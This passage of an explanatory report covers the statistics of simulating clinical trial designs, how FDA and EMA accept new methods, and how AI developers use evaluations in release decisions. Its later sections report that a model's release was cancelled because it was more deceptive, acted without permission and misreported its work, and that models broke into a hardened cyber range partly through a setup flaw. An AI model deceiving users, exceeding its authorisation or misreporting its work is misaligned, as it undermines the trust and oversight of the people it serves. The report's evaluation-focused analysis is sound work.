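The difference matters when telling an acceptable design from an unacceptable one. With 1,000 repetitions, a design whose true Type I error rate is 2.5% will usually give an estimate between 1.5% and 3.5%. The uncorrected rule, with a true rate of 4.2%, will usually give one between 2.9% and 5.4%. An estimate of 3.2% could come from either. With 100,000 repetitions, the first range shrinks to between 2.4% and 2.6%, and the two designs are easy to tell apart. This is why FDA's 2025 draft suggests that sponsors may need 100,000 or more repetitions per scenario for the Type I error rate.

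Fewer repetitions are enough for some purposes. Under the 2019 guidance, 10,000 repetitions might be enough if the sponsor tries many closely spaced scenarios and the estimated rate is below the target in every one. Power estimates can also be less precise, since it rarely matters whether a trial has a 70% or a 71% chance of detecting a real effect. The Monte Carlo standard error of an average, such as the average estimate, is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by √R. In the single-look trial the standard deviation is 2 mmHg, so 1,000 repetitions estimate the average to within about 0.12 mmHg.

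Statisticians can use the same formula to choose R before running the simulation. If they expect coverage of 95% and want a standard error of half a percentage point, they need 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.005², or 1,900, repetitions. Few researchers do this calculation. In the review by Morris and colleagues, 93 of the 100 articles did not mention Monte Carlo standard errors. The most common numbers of repetitions were 500 and 1,000, and only four articles gave any reason for their choice.

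Comparisons between methods are more precise if every method analyses the same simulated patients. Chance variation among the patients then affects all the methods in a similar way, and most of it cancels when the statistician subtracts one method's result from another's. Lee and colleagues describe a version for trial designs, in which the computer first creates a database of patients for each treatment and every design draws its patients from these databases.

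### Checking and reporting the simulation

Simulation code can contain mistakes. Morris and colleagues have seen several good programmers misuse a function in the statistics package Stata that expects a standard deviation, because textbooks usually describe a bell curve by its variance, which is the standard deviation squared. A programmer who entered the variance for the blood-pressure trial would generate patients with a standard deviation of 100 mmHg instead of 10. Testing the code only with a standard deviation of 1 would not reveal the mistake, because 1 squared is 1.

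Lee and colleagues recommend testing each component of the program separately, then trying extreme inputs and inspecting some artificial datasets, and then running the whole program on a simple design with a known answer. For the blood-pressure trial, the statistician could switch off the halfway look and check that the program gives a Type I error rate of 2.5% and a power of 71%. Lee and colleagues also suggest that a second person write the program independently before anyone runs it in full.

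Sometimes the method produces no answer for an artificial dataset, for instance because the calculation never settles on a result. If the statistician drops those runs, the method may look better than it is, since the datasets on which it fails are probably unusual. Morris and colleagues therefore treat the number of failures as the first thing to assess. Of the 85 studies in their review where this number was relevant, only 12 reported it. Morris and colleagues also advise saving the state of the random-number generator before each repetition, so that the programmer can recreate the exact dataset on which the method failed.

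FDA asks for the simulation report before the trial starts and lists eleven things to include. Besides the choices described so far, these include any custom code, with instructions and the starting value for the random numbers, and a discussion of anything that limits the interpretation of the results. The sponsor should also describe a few individual simulated trials, such as one that still fails after its sample size is increased halfway through. A table of averages gives doctors little idea of what they might face at an interim analysis, and Lee and colleagues find such examples useful for starting to discuss it with them.

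The team in the previous section made a useless modification look like an improvement by trying different options and discarding some of them. A report written afterwards can't show what researchers tried and discarded. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* offers a template, based on ADEMP, for registering the plan before the simulation starts.

### A test that can reward a harmful drug

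Even a careful simulation shows only how a design or estimator performs under the scenarios it includes. Statisticians disagree about which scenarios to include when they judge alternatives to the log-rank test for slow-acting immunotherapies.

For each death, the log-rank test calculates the probability that it would fall in the drug group if the drug made no difference. It then adds up the differences between actual and expected deaths in that group. A weighted log-rank test can give later deaths more weight, which raises the power to detect a delayed benefit. The MaxCombo test runs several versions with different weights and uses the most favourable result, with a stricter threshold to account for that choice.

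A problem arises when a drug does harm early. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each group, 400 die on the drug and 200 on placebo in the first year. In the second year, 200 die on the drug and 400 on placebo, which leaves 400 alive in each group. If deaths occur steadily through each year, the drug group never has more patients alive than the placebo group over the two years.

For simplicity, the test can treat each year as a single step. In the first year, half of the 600 deaths would be expected in the drug group, which actually had 100 more than that. At the start of the second year, 600 of the 1,400 survivors are on the drug, so about 257 of that year's 600 deaths would be expected in the drug group, which actually had 57 fewer. The ordinary log-rank test adds these differences to get 43 excess deaths, which is strong evidence of harm. If second-year deaths count three times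 as much, the weighted total becomes 100 − 171 = −71, which is about 2.4 standard errors in the drug's favour and enough to pass a one-sided test at 0.025.

An ordinary simulation would not reveal this. It would represent an ineffective drug by giving both groups identical survival, and the weighted test would declare that drug effective 2.5% of the time, as intended. In scenarios with a delayed benefit, the test would show more power than the log-rank test. Analysis of how the weights work revealed the problem.

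FDA defines the Type I error rate by the worst case under the null hypothesis. If that hypothesis is that the drug does not improve survival, it includes drugs that shorten survival, and these tests fail to control the error rate. Supporters of the tests can reply that the rate is correct for a drug that makes no difference, that such severe early harm is rare, and that doctors would see it in the survival curves regardless of the test result. The calculation proves that the error is possible, but how much it should count against a test depends on a medical judgment about how plausible early harm is for a particular drug.

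### A stopping rule that assumed two trials would agree

Sponsors also plan to stop trials for futility, when the results so far suggest that success is unlikely. According to FDA's 2019 guidance, adding a futility rule that the sponsor is free to ignore does not increase the Type I error rate. But a bad rule may lead the sponsor to abandon a drug that works, and a sponsor that simulated only ineffective drugs would miss this problem.

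In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two trials of aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, after an interim analysis for futility. The trials had the same design, and Biogen forecast each one's chance of success from their combined results, assuming the drug would have a similar effect in both. Biogen then analysed the larger set of data collected up to the stop and found that the high dose had beaten placebo in one trial but not in the other.

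The assumption about how the remaining patients will respond can change whether a trial is stopped early. A sponsor is running two copies of the blood-pressure trial, each with a single test of success at the end, and will stop both if each has less than a 20% chance of success. Halfway through, the drug is ahead of placebo by 4 mmHg in trial A and behind by 2 mmHg in trial B. Trial B has almost no chance of success under either of the following assumptions. If the remaining patients in trial A respond like those already in it, its chance of success is about 52%, and the sponsor continues it. If they respond like the average of the two trials, an advantage of only 1 mmHg, its chance is about 16%, and the sponsor stops both trials.

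Combining the results was defensible, because with so few patients a 6 mmHg gap between two identical trials could easily be due to chance, and a forecast from one trial alone is less precise. But to learn how much worse the rule would perform if the trials really differed, a sponsor would have to simulate them with different true effects.

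## What do drug regulators ask for before they accept a new method?

A sponsor that has simulated a new trial design still has to persuade a regulator to accept it. The sponsor can seek agreement on that one trial, or a method's developers can ask the regulator to accept the method for any trial within a stated context of use.

Either way, regulators don't accept a method on its reputation alone. In May 2026, statisticians from Europe's network of medicines regulators met the industry group for which Devenport and colleagues wrote their account. According to the minutes published by the group's federation, EFSPI (2026), the regulators complained that proposals often disregard basics such as unbiased estimation and control of the Type I error rate. Some sponsors even treat a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect. The regulators want to know why a sponsor needs the new method.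 For Bayesian methods, they generally don't accept published papers as a justification unless the sponsor also explains why the method suits its own trial.

### Agreement on one trial

FDA runs a programme for sponsors who want to discuss an unusual trial design in detail. It began as a pilot in 2018, partly because few trials intended to support approval had used such designs. Under the current rules, set out in FDA's *Complex Innovative Trial Design Meeting Program*, the agency selects one or two proposals a quarter. It gives priority to designs whose error rates can only be found by simulation, and to trials that could support approval. It also considers how innovative the design is and whether patients with the disease have few other treatments.

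To be eligible, a sponsor must already have a file open with FDA for the drug and must intend to run the trial. The trial can't be the drug's first in people, and the sponsor needs enough clinical information to plan it. The request can be no longer than 25 pages and must include a simulation plan with the parameter values to be tried, along with preliminary error rates and power for several plausible scenarios.

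If FDA grants the request, it offers two meetings about the same design. The first covers the reasons for the design, the analysis plan and the simulations. At least 30 days before it, the sponsor sends a full simulation report, the random seeds and commented code, preferably in a common language such as R or SAS. The second meeting takes place about 90 days after FDA receives an updated package and covers the sponsor's changes. A sponsor that is satisfied after the first meeting can skip the second and start the trial.

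FDA's *Complex Innovative Trial Design Paired Meeting Program Frequently Asked Questions* also says the package should include a brief history of the designs the sponsor considered, with the main results for the rejected ones and the reasons for dropping them. This makes it harder to hide the kind of selective reporting that Pawel and colleagues demonstrated, although FDA still depends on the sponsor to write the history honestly.

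In return for the extra meetings, the sponsor lets FDA publish details of the trial design even if the drug has not been approved, so other companies can learn from it. The two sides must agree on what can be published before FDA grants the first meeting. This usually includes the estimand, the rules for changing the trial, the statistical model, and the simulation scenarios and results. The names of the sponsor and the drug can usually stay private. FDA does not publish the proposals it turns down.

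FDA (2020), in its guidance on discussing complex designs, describes one proposal from the pilot, a trial of several treatments for several chronic pain conditions. Patients rate their pain on a numeric scale, and the analysis compares each treatment with placebo. Treatments for the same condition can share information from placebo patients. A treatment's results in one condition can also influence the estimate of its effect in another, which statisticians call borrowing. Separate trials would need a new placebo group for each treatment and would estimate its effect in each condition independently.

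The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible effect is before the new data arrive. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each effect is afterwards.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a drug's results in other conditions suggest that it will lower knee pain by 1 point on a ten-point scale. The statistician borrows from those results by using a bell curve centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0.4, as the prior. The estimate from the knee patients has a standard error of 0.4, so it gets the same weight as the prior, and the combined estimate is the average of the two. The sponsor will declare success if the posterior probability of any benefit is above 97.5%.

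Borrowing reduces the margin by which the drug must beat placebo among the knee patients from 0.78 points to 0.11. If the drug really lowers knee pain by 1 point, borrowing raises its chance of passing from 71% to 99%. If the drug works in the other conditions but not in the knee, borrowing raises its chance of passing from 2.5% to 39%.

The argument for such a design therefore depends on how similar the conditions are, which is a medical question. FDA asks a sponsor that borrows information to explain where it came from, why it is relevant, and how the sponsor avoided choosing only the favourable parts. The sponsor should also show how the operating characteristics change with a different prior.

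If FDA agrees at the meetings that a design is suitable, the agreement covers only that design's context of use within one development programme. The same design might be unsuitable for another type of drug or another disease. The agreement also does not have the status of a Special Protocol Assessment, the agency's formal procedure for agreeing on a trial's design.

### When is a Bayesian result good enough?

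In an ordinary trial, FDA almost always expects a one-sided Type I error rate of no more than 2.5%. The knee-pain example far exceeds that limit if the drug works only in other conditions. In January 2026, the agency published a draft on what to use instead of that limit, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. FDA had already approved Rebyota, a treatment to prevent a recurring gut infection, in 2022 after a trial whose main analysis was Bayesian and borrowed data from an earlier trial of the same product.

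A Bayesian success criterion usually has the form

Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the true effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability required. In the knee-pain example, a is 0 and c is 97.5%. The draft describes several ways to choose these numbers.

One option is to set c so that the Type I error rate is the usual 2.5%. FDA considers this suitable when the prior contains little or no outside information and the sponsor uses Bayesian methods mainly to run a complex adaptive trial. In the blood-pressure trial with one look at the results, a prior that favours no particular effect and a c of 97.5% give exactly the ordinary test. With two looks, the same c gives a Type I error rate of 4.2%, as found earlier for the uncorrected rule. Raising c to about 98.5% at both looks brings the rate back to 2.5% and reproduces Pocock's rule. In more complicated designs,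 the statistician finds c by simulation.

Another approach is to interpret the posterior probability directly. If the posterior probability that a drug works is 98%, the chance that it does not is 2%, and the sponsor and FDA can discuss whether 2% is low enough for the disease being treated. This suits trials that borrow outside data, but the 2% is only as trustworthy as the prior. If a sponsor left an unfavourable earlier trial out of the prior, the resulting probability would look just as precise.

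The criterion can also depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, which statisticians call its loss. Suppose approving an ineffective drug would do nine times as much harm as rejecting an effective one. If p is the probability that the drug works, approval has the smaller expected loss when 9 × (1 − p) is less than p, which means p is above 90%. Similarly, a threshold of 97.5% implies that a wrong approval is 39 times as bad as a wrong rejection. For a fatal disease with no treatment, many people would choose a lower ratio. FDA accepts that such a calculation could include side effects and the availability of other drugs, but someone still has to put numbers on the harms.

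### How often is a positive result correct?

Doctors and patients probably care more about what proportion of the drugs that pass are effective than about the Type I error rate. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter their final trials and 300 of them work. With 90% power and a Type I error rate of 2.5%, an average of 270 effective drugs and 17.5 of the 700 ineffective ones will pass. About 94% of the drugs that pass (270 out of 287.5) are therefore effective.

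If only 100 of the 1,000 drugs worked, 90 effective and 22.5 ineffective drugs would pass the same test with the same error rates, so a positive result would be correct 80% of the time. A statistician has to assume how many of the candidates work to calculate that percentage, but not to calculate the Type I error rate.

When FDA and the sponsor agree that a trial need not be calibrated to the Type I error rate, the operating characteristics FDA lists include the probability of a correct decision. To estimate this probability by simulation, the statistician needs two kinds of prior. The trial's final analysis uses the analysis prior, while the design prior generates the true effects in the simulated trials. If the two were always identical, the simulation would never show what happens when the analysis prior is wrong.

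In the knee-pain example, the analysis prior assumes that the drug will probably work about as well in the knee as elsewhere. One design prior might assign a 90% chance to this and a 10% chance to the drug having no effect on the knee. A declaration of success would then be correct about 96% of the time. Under a more pessimistic design prior, with only a 50% chance that the drug works in the knee, that falls to 72%. Without borrowing, it would be 97% even under the pessimistic prior, although the trial would miss more drugs that work. FDA recommends including pessimistic design priors, but the simulation cannot be used to determine which design prior is right.

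Some Bayesians object to using the Type I error rate at all. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) cites the statistician Frank Harrell, who argues that tying Bayesian decisions to this rate causes confusion, because decision-makers need the probability that the drug works given the data. Harrell is right that this probability differs from the Type I error rate and is closer to what a decision-maker wants. But a company has a financial interest in choosing an optimistic prior, and an error rate that doesn't depend on the prior protects regulators against this. At the May 2026 meeting, the European regulators said they were neither for nor against Bayesian methods, but still had concerns about Type I error in trials meant to confirm that a drug works.

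### Acceptance for a context of use

Some methods solve problems that many trials share, and discussing every trial separately takes a lot of time. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, can issue a qualification opinion on such a method. FDA uses a "fit-for-purpose" designation. According to FDA's *Drug Development Tools* page, the agency created this designation for tools that keep changing and so can't receive formal qualification. The page lists four such tools: three statistical methods and a model of how Alzheimer's disease progresses.

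All three statistical methods are for choosing a dose. Both agencies have accepted one of them, MCP-Mod (multiple comparison procedure and modelling). In a phase II trial, a sponsor typically gives different groups of patients different doses and uses the results to choose a dose for the larger phase III trials. The traditional analysis compares the doses in pairs, often each one with placebo. This makes poor use of the data, because the results at 20 mg and 80 mg can also help estimate the effect of 40 mg.

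Before the trial, a team using MCP-Mod chooses several plausible shapes for the curve that relates dose to effect, such as a straight line or a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. After the trial, the statistician tests for each shape, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. If at least one test succeeds, the statistician fits a curve and uses it to estimate the dose that gives the desired effect. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 8 × dose/(dose + 20) mmHg, with the dose in milligrams. The sponsor wants a fall of 5 mmHg, but the trial tested only 20 mg and 40 mg, which give falls of 4 and 5.3 mmHg. The sponsor can use the curve to estimate that the dose it needs is about 33 mg.

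Much of the evidence in EMA's *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology* (2014) came from simulations, along with worked examples and real trials. EMA found the first simulations extensive but somewhat theoretical, because they left out the way most companies ran these trials. It asked for comparisons with a common design that tests only two active doses, and with the traditional analysis improved as far as possible. The applicant compared MCP-Mod with five traditional approaches. Some occasionally did slightly better than MCP-Mod, but none did consistently well. Some did well when the true dose-response curve was a straight line, but were among the worst at estimating the curve and the right dose when it levelled off.

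EMA limited its opinion to exploratory dose-finding trials with a single outcome. Fitting a curve requires at least four doses, including placebo. The opinion doesn't cover vaccines, long-acting biological drugs, gene and cell therapies, or validation of the software. EMA doesn't require strict control of the Type I error rate at this stage, since a phase III trial comes afterwards.

FDA designated MCP-Mod fit for purpose in May 2016, after two teams reviewed it. Rekić, in *U.S. FDA Qualification of The MCP-Mod Procedure*, independently repeated the applicants' simulations and got the same results. The review also noted that when the true curve was not among the shapes chosen in advance, power was 14 percentage points below the average for the other curves. This may be uncommon, because one standard levelling-off curve adequately described all but one of the 33 drugs in an earlier analysis.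 MCP-Mod clearly outperformed the traditional comparisons with placebo, but did about as well as other methods based on curves.

The second team, Alosh, Nie and Price, endorsed the method but pointed out in *Statistical Review and Evaluation* that it gave no guidance on what to do if none of the chosen curves was correct. The method also handled only one outcome at a time, although a sponsor choosing a dose has to weigh benefits against side effects.

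### An error in a published method

FDA's review of another method, the Bayesian Optimal Interval (BOIN) design, found mistakes that peer review had missed. BOIN is for phase I cancer trials, which look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. Researchers treat a few patients at a time and compare the share who have a serious side effect with two limits fixed in advance. If the target rate of serious side effects is 30%, they might raise the dose when the share is below about 24%, lower it when the share is above about 36%, and otherwise keep it the same.

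Liu and Yuan published the design in a leading statistics journal in 2015. Yuan applied to FDA in March 2020, and the agency's reviewers found technical problems in the paper's mathematical derivation. After several rounds of questions, Yuan revised both the derivation and the design. In December 2021 FDA accepted only the revised design, according to its *Determination Letter*. The agency also recommended that Yuan submit a correction to the journal and make sure the software matched the revised version.

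The application also included simulations in which BOIN generally performed well against other designs. These results did not show that the derivation was sound, and someone had to check the mathematics to find the problems. FDA accepted only the version that the applicant had tested, which was one of two in the paper and used one particular prior. It warned that the method might be inaccurate when side effects appear late, or when a higher dose does not always cause more of them, as can happen with combinations of drugs.

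### Accepting part of a method

EMA sometimes accepts one part of a method and not another. PROCOVA (prognostic covariate adjustment) trains a model, which may use machine learning, on data from earlier patients to predict how each patient in a new trial would do on placebo. The statistician then adjusts for this prediction as a covariate. If the predictions are good, a smaller trial can give the same precision.

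EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) rests on mathematical results, simulations and a new analysis of a completed Alzheimer's trial. EMA accepted the adjustment for randomised trials that have enough patients and a continuous outcome, such as blood pressure. It declined to qualify any standard procedure for building the prediction model, because the applicant had explored only specific settings and nobody could know in advance whether prediction would work in others.

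EMA could separate the two because, in a large enough trial, a bad model does not make an ineffective drug more likely to pass. Randomisation gives both groups a similar mix of patients, so even useless predictions don't favour either group. However, the sponsor risks losing power. If predictions have a correlation of r with the outcome, adjusting for them multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.5, the blood-pressure trial could enrol 76 patients instead of 100 and keep its power of 71%. If the correlation were only 0.3 in the new trial, those 76 patients would give a power of about 63%, while the Type I error rate would stay at 2.5%. EMA therefore wants sponsors to check the model on data it was not trained on, and to allow for the correlation being lower than expected.

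The mathematics was not new either. Replying to a comment on its draft opinion, EMA agreed that people had used the procedure before. The opinion lets sponsors adjust for patients' characteristics in other ways, and the opinions on MCP-Mod and BOIN likewise allow other dose-finding methods.

Regulators and industry statisticians still disagreed about such predictions after qualification. At the meeting in May 2026, the European regulators said that an EMA opinion covers a specific context of use, not the principle of a new method. They called scores that combine many measurements problematic because people can't interpret them, and worried that every company would bring its own. The industry statisticians replied that it was unclear why a score needs to be interpretable if its only purpose is to make the estimate more precise. EMA's own finding that the error rate does not depend on the model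 supports them. The regulators' other concern, that a smaller trial may be large enough to show that a drug works but too small to reveal its side effects, is harder to answer.

### Disputes over the draft rules

Companies have also objected to how much justification regulators want for adaptive trials. ICH's draft E20 guideline, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), was meant to give sponsors one set of principles across regions. It calls on them to justify the need to adapt a trial and to weigh the advantages against any added uncertainty about the results. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that EMA received 22 comments on the draft. Most of the groups quoted in the article welcomed a common guideline, but several wanted changes.

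EFPIA, the European drug companies' trade association, objected most strongly. In its submission, published in EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026), it argued that sponsors should often have to justify *not* adapting a trial. A trial with no early look at the results may keep giving patients an ineffective drug long after the data could have shown that it doesn't work. EFPIA also complained that the draft treats every adaptive design as poorly understood, including group sequential designs, which companies have used for years.

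EFPIA's members would have to pay for the extra simulations, but its argument is good for simple designs. Formulas already give the error rates of a standard group sequential design, so a long simulation report would add little. The argument is weaker for complex designs that have no such formulas. The Association of Clinical Research Organizations, whose members run trials for drug companies, suggested as a compromise that the amount of comparison depend on the scale and impact of the adaptation.

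Regulators also had trouble agreeing about Bayesian methods. Petavy and Rerhou Rantell (2025), writing for the group that wrote E20, reported in *Moving towards harmonisation for (confirmatory) trials with an adaptive design* that the group had easily agreed on most types of adaptation, including early stopping with conventional statistics. It had found it hard to decide whether E20 should set general requirements for Bayesian methods in confirmatory trials or only requirements specific to adaptive designs. The group asked the public for examples of useful Bayesian methods that don't involve borrowing. EFPIA replied that most Bayesian analyses borrow little or no outside information, and that borrowing deserves its own guideline.

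Neither E20 nor FDA's Bayesian guidance appears to have been final by early December 2026. The guideline that ICH's assembly finalized in June was an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*. In November, RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reported the adoption of a guideline on testing how long medicines keep.

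## Which statistics feed AI deployment decisions, and how do they work?

A drug company planning its final trials knows roughly what Type I error rate the FDA will accept. AI developers write their own release rules, and the published ones mostly describe dangerous abilities but seldom specify which test would detect them or what score would indicate them.

### From a test result to a release

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to have something closer to a fixed rule. An older edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain thresholds, or if the model had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first edition also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next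 level.

"Sufficiently far" proved hard to measure. The policy once mentioned a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, the company found that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

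Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still lists abilities that call for stronger protection, including the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. But Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has reached a threshold. It instead recommends making a "strong argument" for safety, and concedes that developers may disagree about what a good one looks like.

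One of the thresholds does contain numbers. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The threshold is also met if overall AI capabilities start to improve twice as fast as before and automation is a plausible cause. To check whether the pace has doubled, the company needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress.

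The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical, for each severe risk the company tracks. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. A model can reach the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Staff weigh the test results with other evidence, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

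Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, has similar "critical capability levels". The company also sets alert thresholds on early-warning tests, so that an alert should come before a model becomes dangerous. Deciding how early it should come also requires judgement.

Words such as "significantly" leave each company to choose its own measurements. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that all three companies promise to track how much their models help people do harm, but use different tasks, criteria and reporting practices. This makes their results impossible to compare.

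### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after testing its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to reach external tools when that could be unsafe.

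Jain mentioned a bar but gave no score or cut-off, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short. The decision does show that OpenAI did not let an improvement in one trait make up for a decline in another. An average over all the alignment tests might have hidden the decline, especially if the two changes were connected. They plausibly were, because a model that gives up less easily may also be less inclined to stop and ask.

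Calling a model "more deceptive than its predecessor" compares two uncertain figures. Suppose the older model misreports its work in 30 of 1,000 test tasks and the newer one in 45 of another 1,000. The difference is 1.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.85, so a 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 3.2 points. A developer that withheld only significantly worse models would release the newer one, but a developer that wanted to rule out an increase of two points would withhold it on the same data.

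### Twelve runs on one network

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a result that bears on OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a cyber range (a simulated computer network for testing attacks) with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The model started on a computer connected to this network but had no login for its Windows systems. To succeed, it had to take control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled form of an administrator's password.

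GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the unfinished run to an unrelated infrastructure problem. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Because both newer models had perfect scores, only time and cost distinguished them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

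If GPT-6.2 Astra's runs were independent and equally likely to succeed, an exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate on this one network is 74% to 100%. Twelve more runs on that network would narrow the interval but would not show how the rate varies between networks, just as treating one patient twelve times would not show how a drug works in other people.

The interval also doesn't account for a mistake in the test setup. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfigured router let the model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The model could then reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. AISI had meant to test an attack from outside, but the models could skip part of it, so in drug-trial terms the estimate is biased for the intended estimand. Repeating the test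 on the same range would not average out this error. Someone would have to fix the router and run the test again to find out how much it mattered.

Other conditions also affect what the result means. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A guarded company network would probably be harder to break into. But AISI said a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

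AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical. The setup error weakens that conclusion less than it weakens the success rate, because the rating depends on whether a model can carry out this kind of attack at all. The models still had to attack hardened services, which they did by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. GPT-5.6 Sol could not do this on the same range. Real networks have configuration errors too, although a network with a misconfigured router is arguably not well defended.

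OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model about two weeks earlier, so the rating did not prevent a release. Whether the release was safe depends partly on how well the safeguards work, which AISI's test could not measure because AISI had switched them off.

### Benchmark scores and related questions

Most evaluation statistics are simpler than this. If a model answers 70% of a benchmark's 500 questions correctly, the textbook standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2.0 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points either way.

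That formula treats the questions as independent draws from a large pool of similar ones. But a reading test may ask ten questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong. Drug statisticians face the same problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment, because patients at one clinic tend to resemble one another. In 2024 Evan Miller, then at Anthropic, published *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which recommended the standard remedy for language-model benchmarks. It is called a clustered standard error:

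SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ_g ( Σ_i (s_i − s̄) )² ],

where n is the number of questions, s_i is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The inner sum covers the questions in one group, and the outer sum covers all the groups.

The formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them. Suppose the average score is 0.7 and the model gets all ten questions about one passage right. Each answer scores 0.3 above average. If the questions were independent, they would contribute 10 × 0.3², or 0.9, to the sum under the square root. As a group they contribute (10 × 0.3)², or 9. In a group where the model does well on some questions and badly on others, the deviations mostly cancel.

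When the groups are all the same size, the design effect shows how much the variance grows:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. With 50 groups of 10 questions and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 500 questions carry as much information as about 135 independent ones. The standard error grows from 2.0 points to 3.9, and the confidence interval should extend nearly 8 points either way. An analyst who used the textbook formula would report a "95%" interval with a true coverage of about 69%.

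Miller found that on some popular benchmarks the clustered standard error was more than three times the unclustered one. But the correction needs a reasonably large number of independent groups. With only one group, as in AISI's test of a single network, the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. The analyst also has to know which questions belong together. If two passages come from the same textbook but are put in separate groups, the interval may still be too narrow.

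Miller also recommended comparing two models question by question when both have taken the same test. If each score has a standard error of 3.9 points and the errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 5.6 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the models tend to get the same questions wrong, it falls to 3.9 points. This improves precision as much as doubling the number of questions would, without adding any. Simulation studies gain precision in the same way when every method analyses the same artificial patients.

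### Time horizons

A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions are. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. A four-hour horizon refers to the time a skilled person would need. The model may finish much sooner, or fail.

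To estimate the horizon, METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. This is an ordinary logistic regression on the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as going from ten hours to twenty.

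With a horizon of four hours and a β of 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. With the same horizon and a β of 0.5, it reaches 80% only on tasks of 15 minutes or less. Someone deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised would probably care more about the 80% figure, or a stricter one. Someone worried about misuse might care about tasks on which the model succeeds one time in five, because an attacker can try again.

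The estimate becomes unstable when a model can do nearly every task in the test. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours, there are 20 of them, and the curve has a β of 1. If the model completes 18, the horizon estimated from those tasks is 16 × 0.9/0.1, or 144 hours. Completing one more roughly doubles the estimate, to 304 hours, and both figures are far longer than any task the model attempted. METR's Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, kept the same kind of curve but enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, including more long ones, which helps only until models can do the new tasks too.

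The tasks also come in families that need similar skills, so the clustering problem applies here too. METR accounts for it with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws families, tasks and runs at random from the data and recalculates the horizon each time. The resulting interval covers the uncertainty from sampling tasks, but not the uncertainty about whether tidy, automatically scored software tasks represent the work a model will do after release.

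### Capability indices

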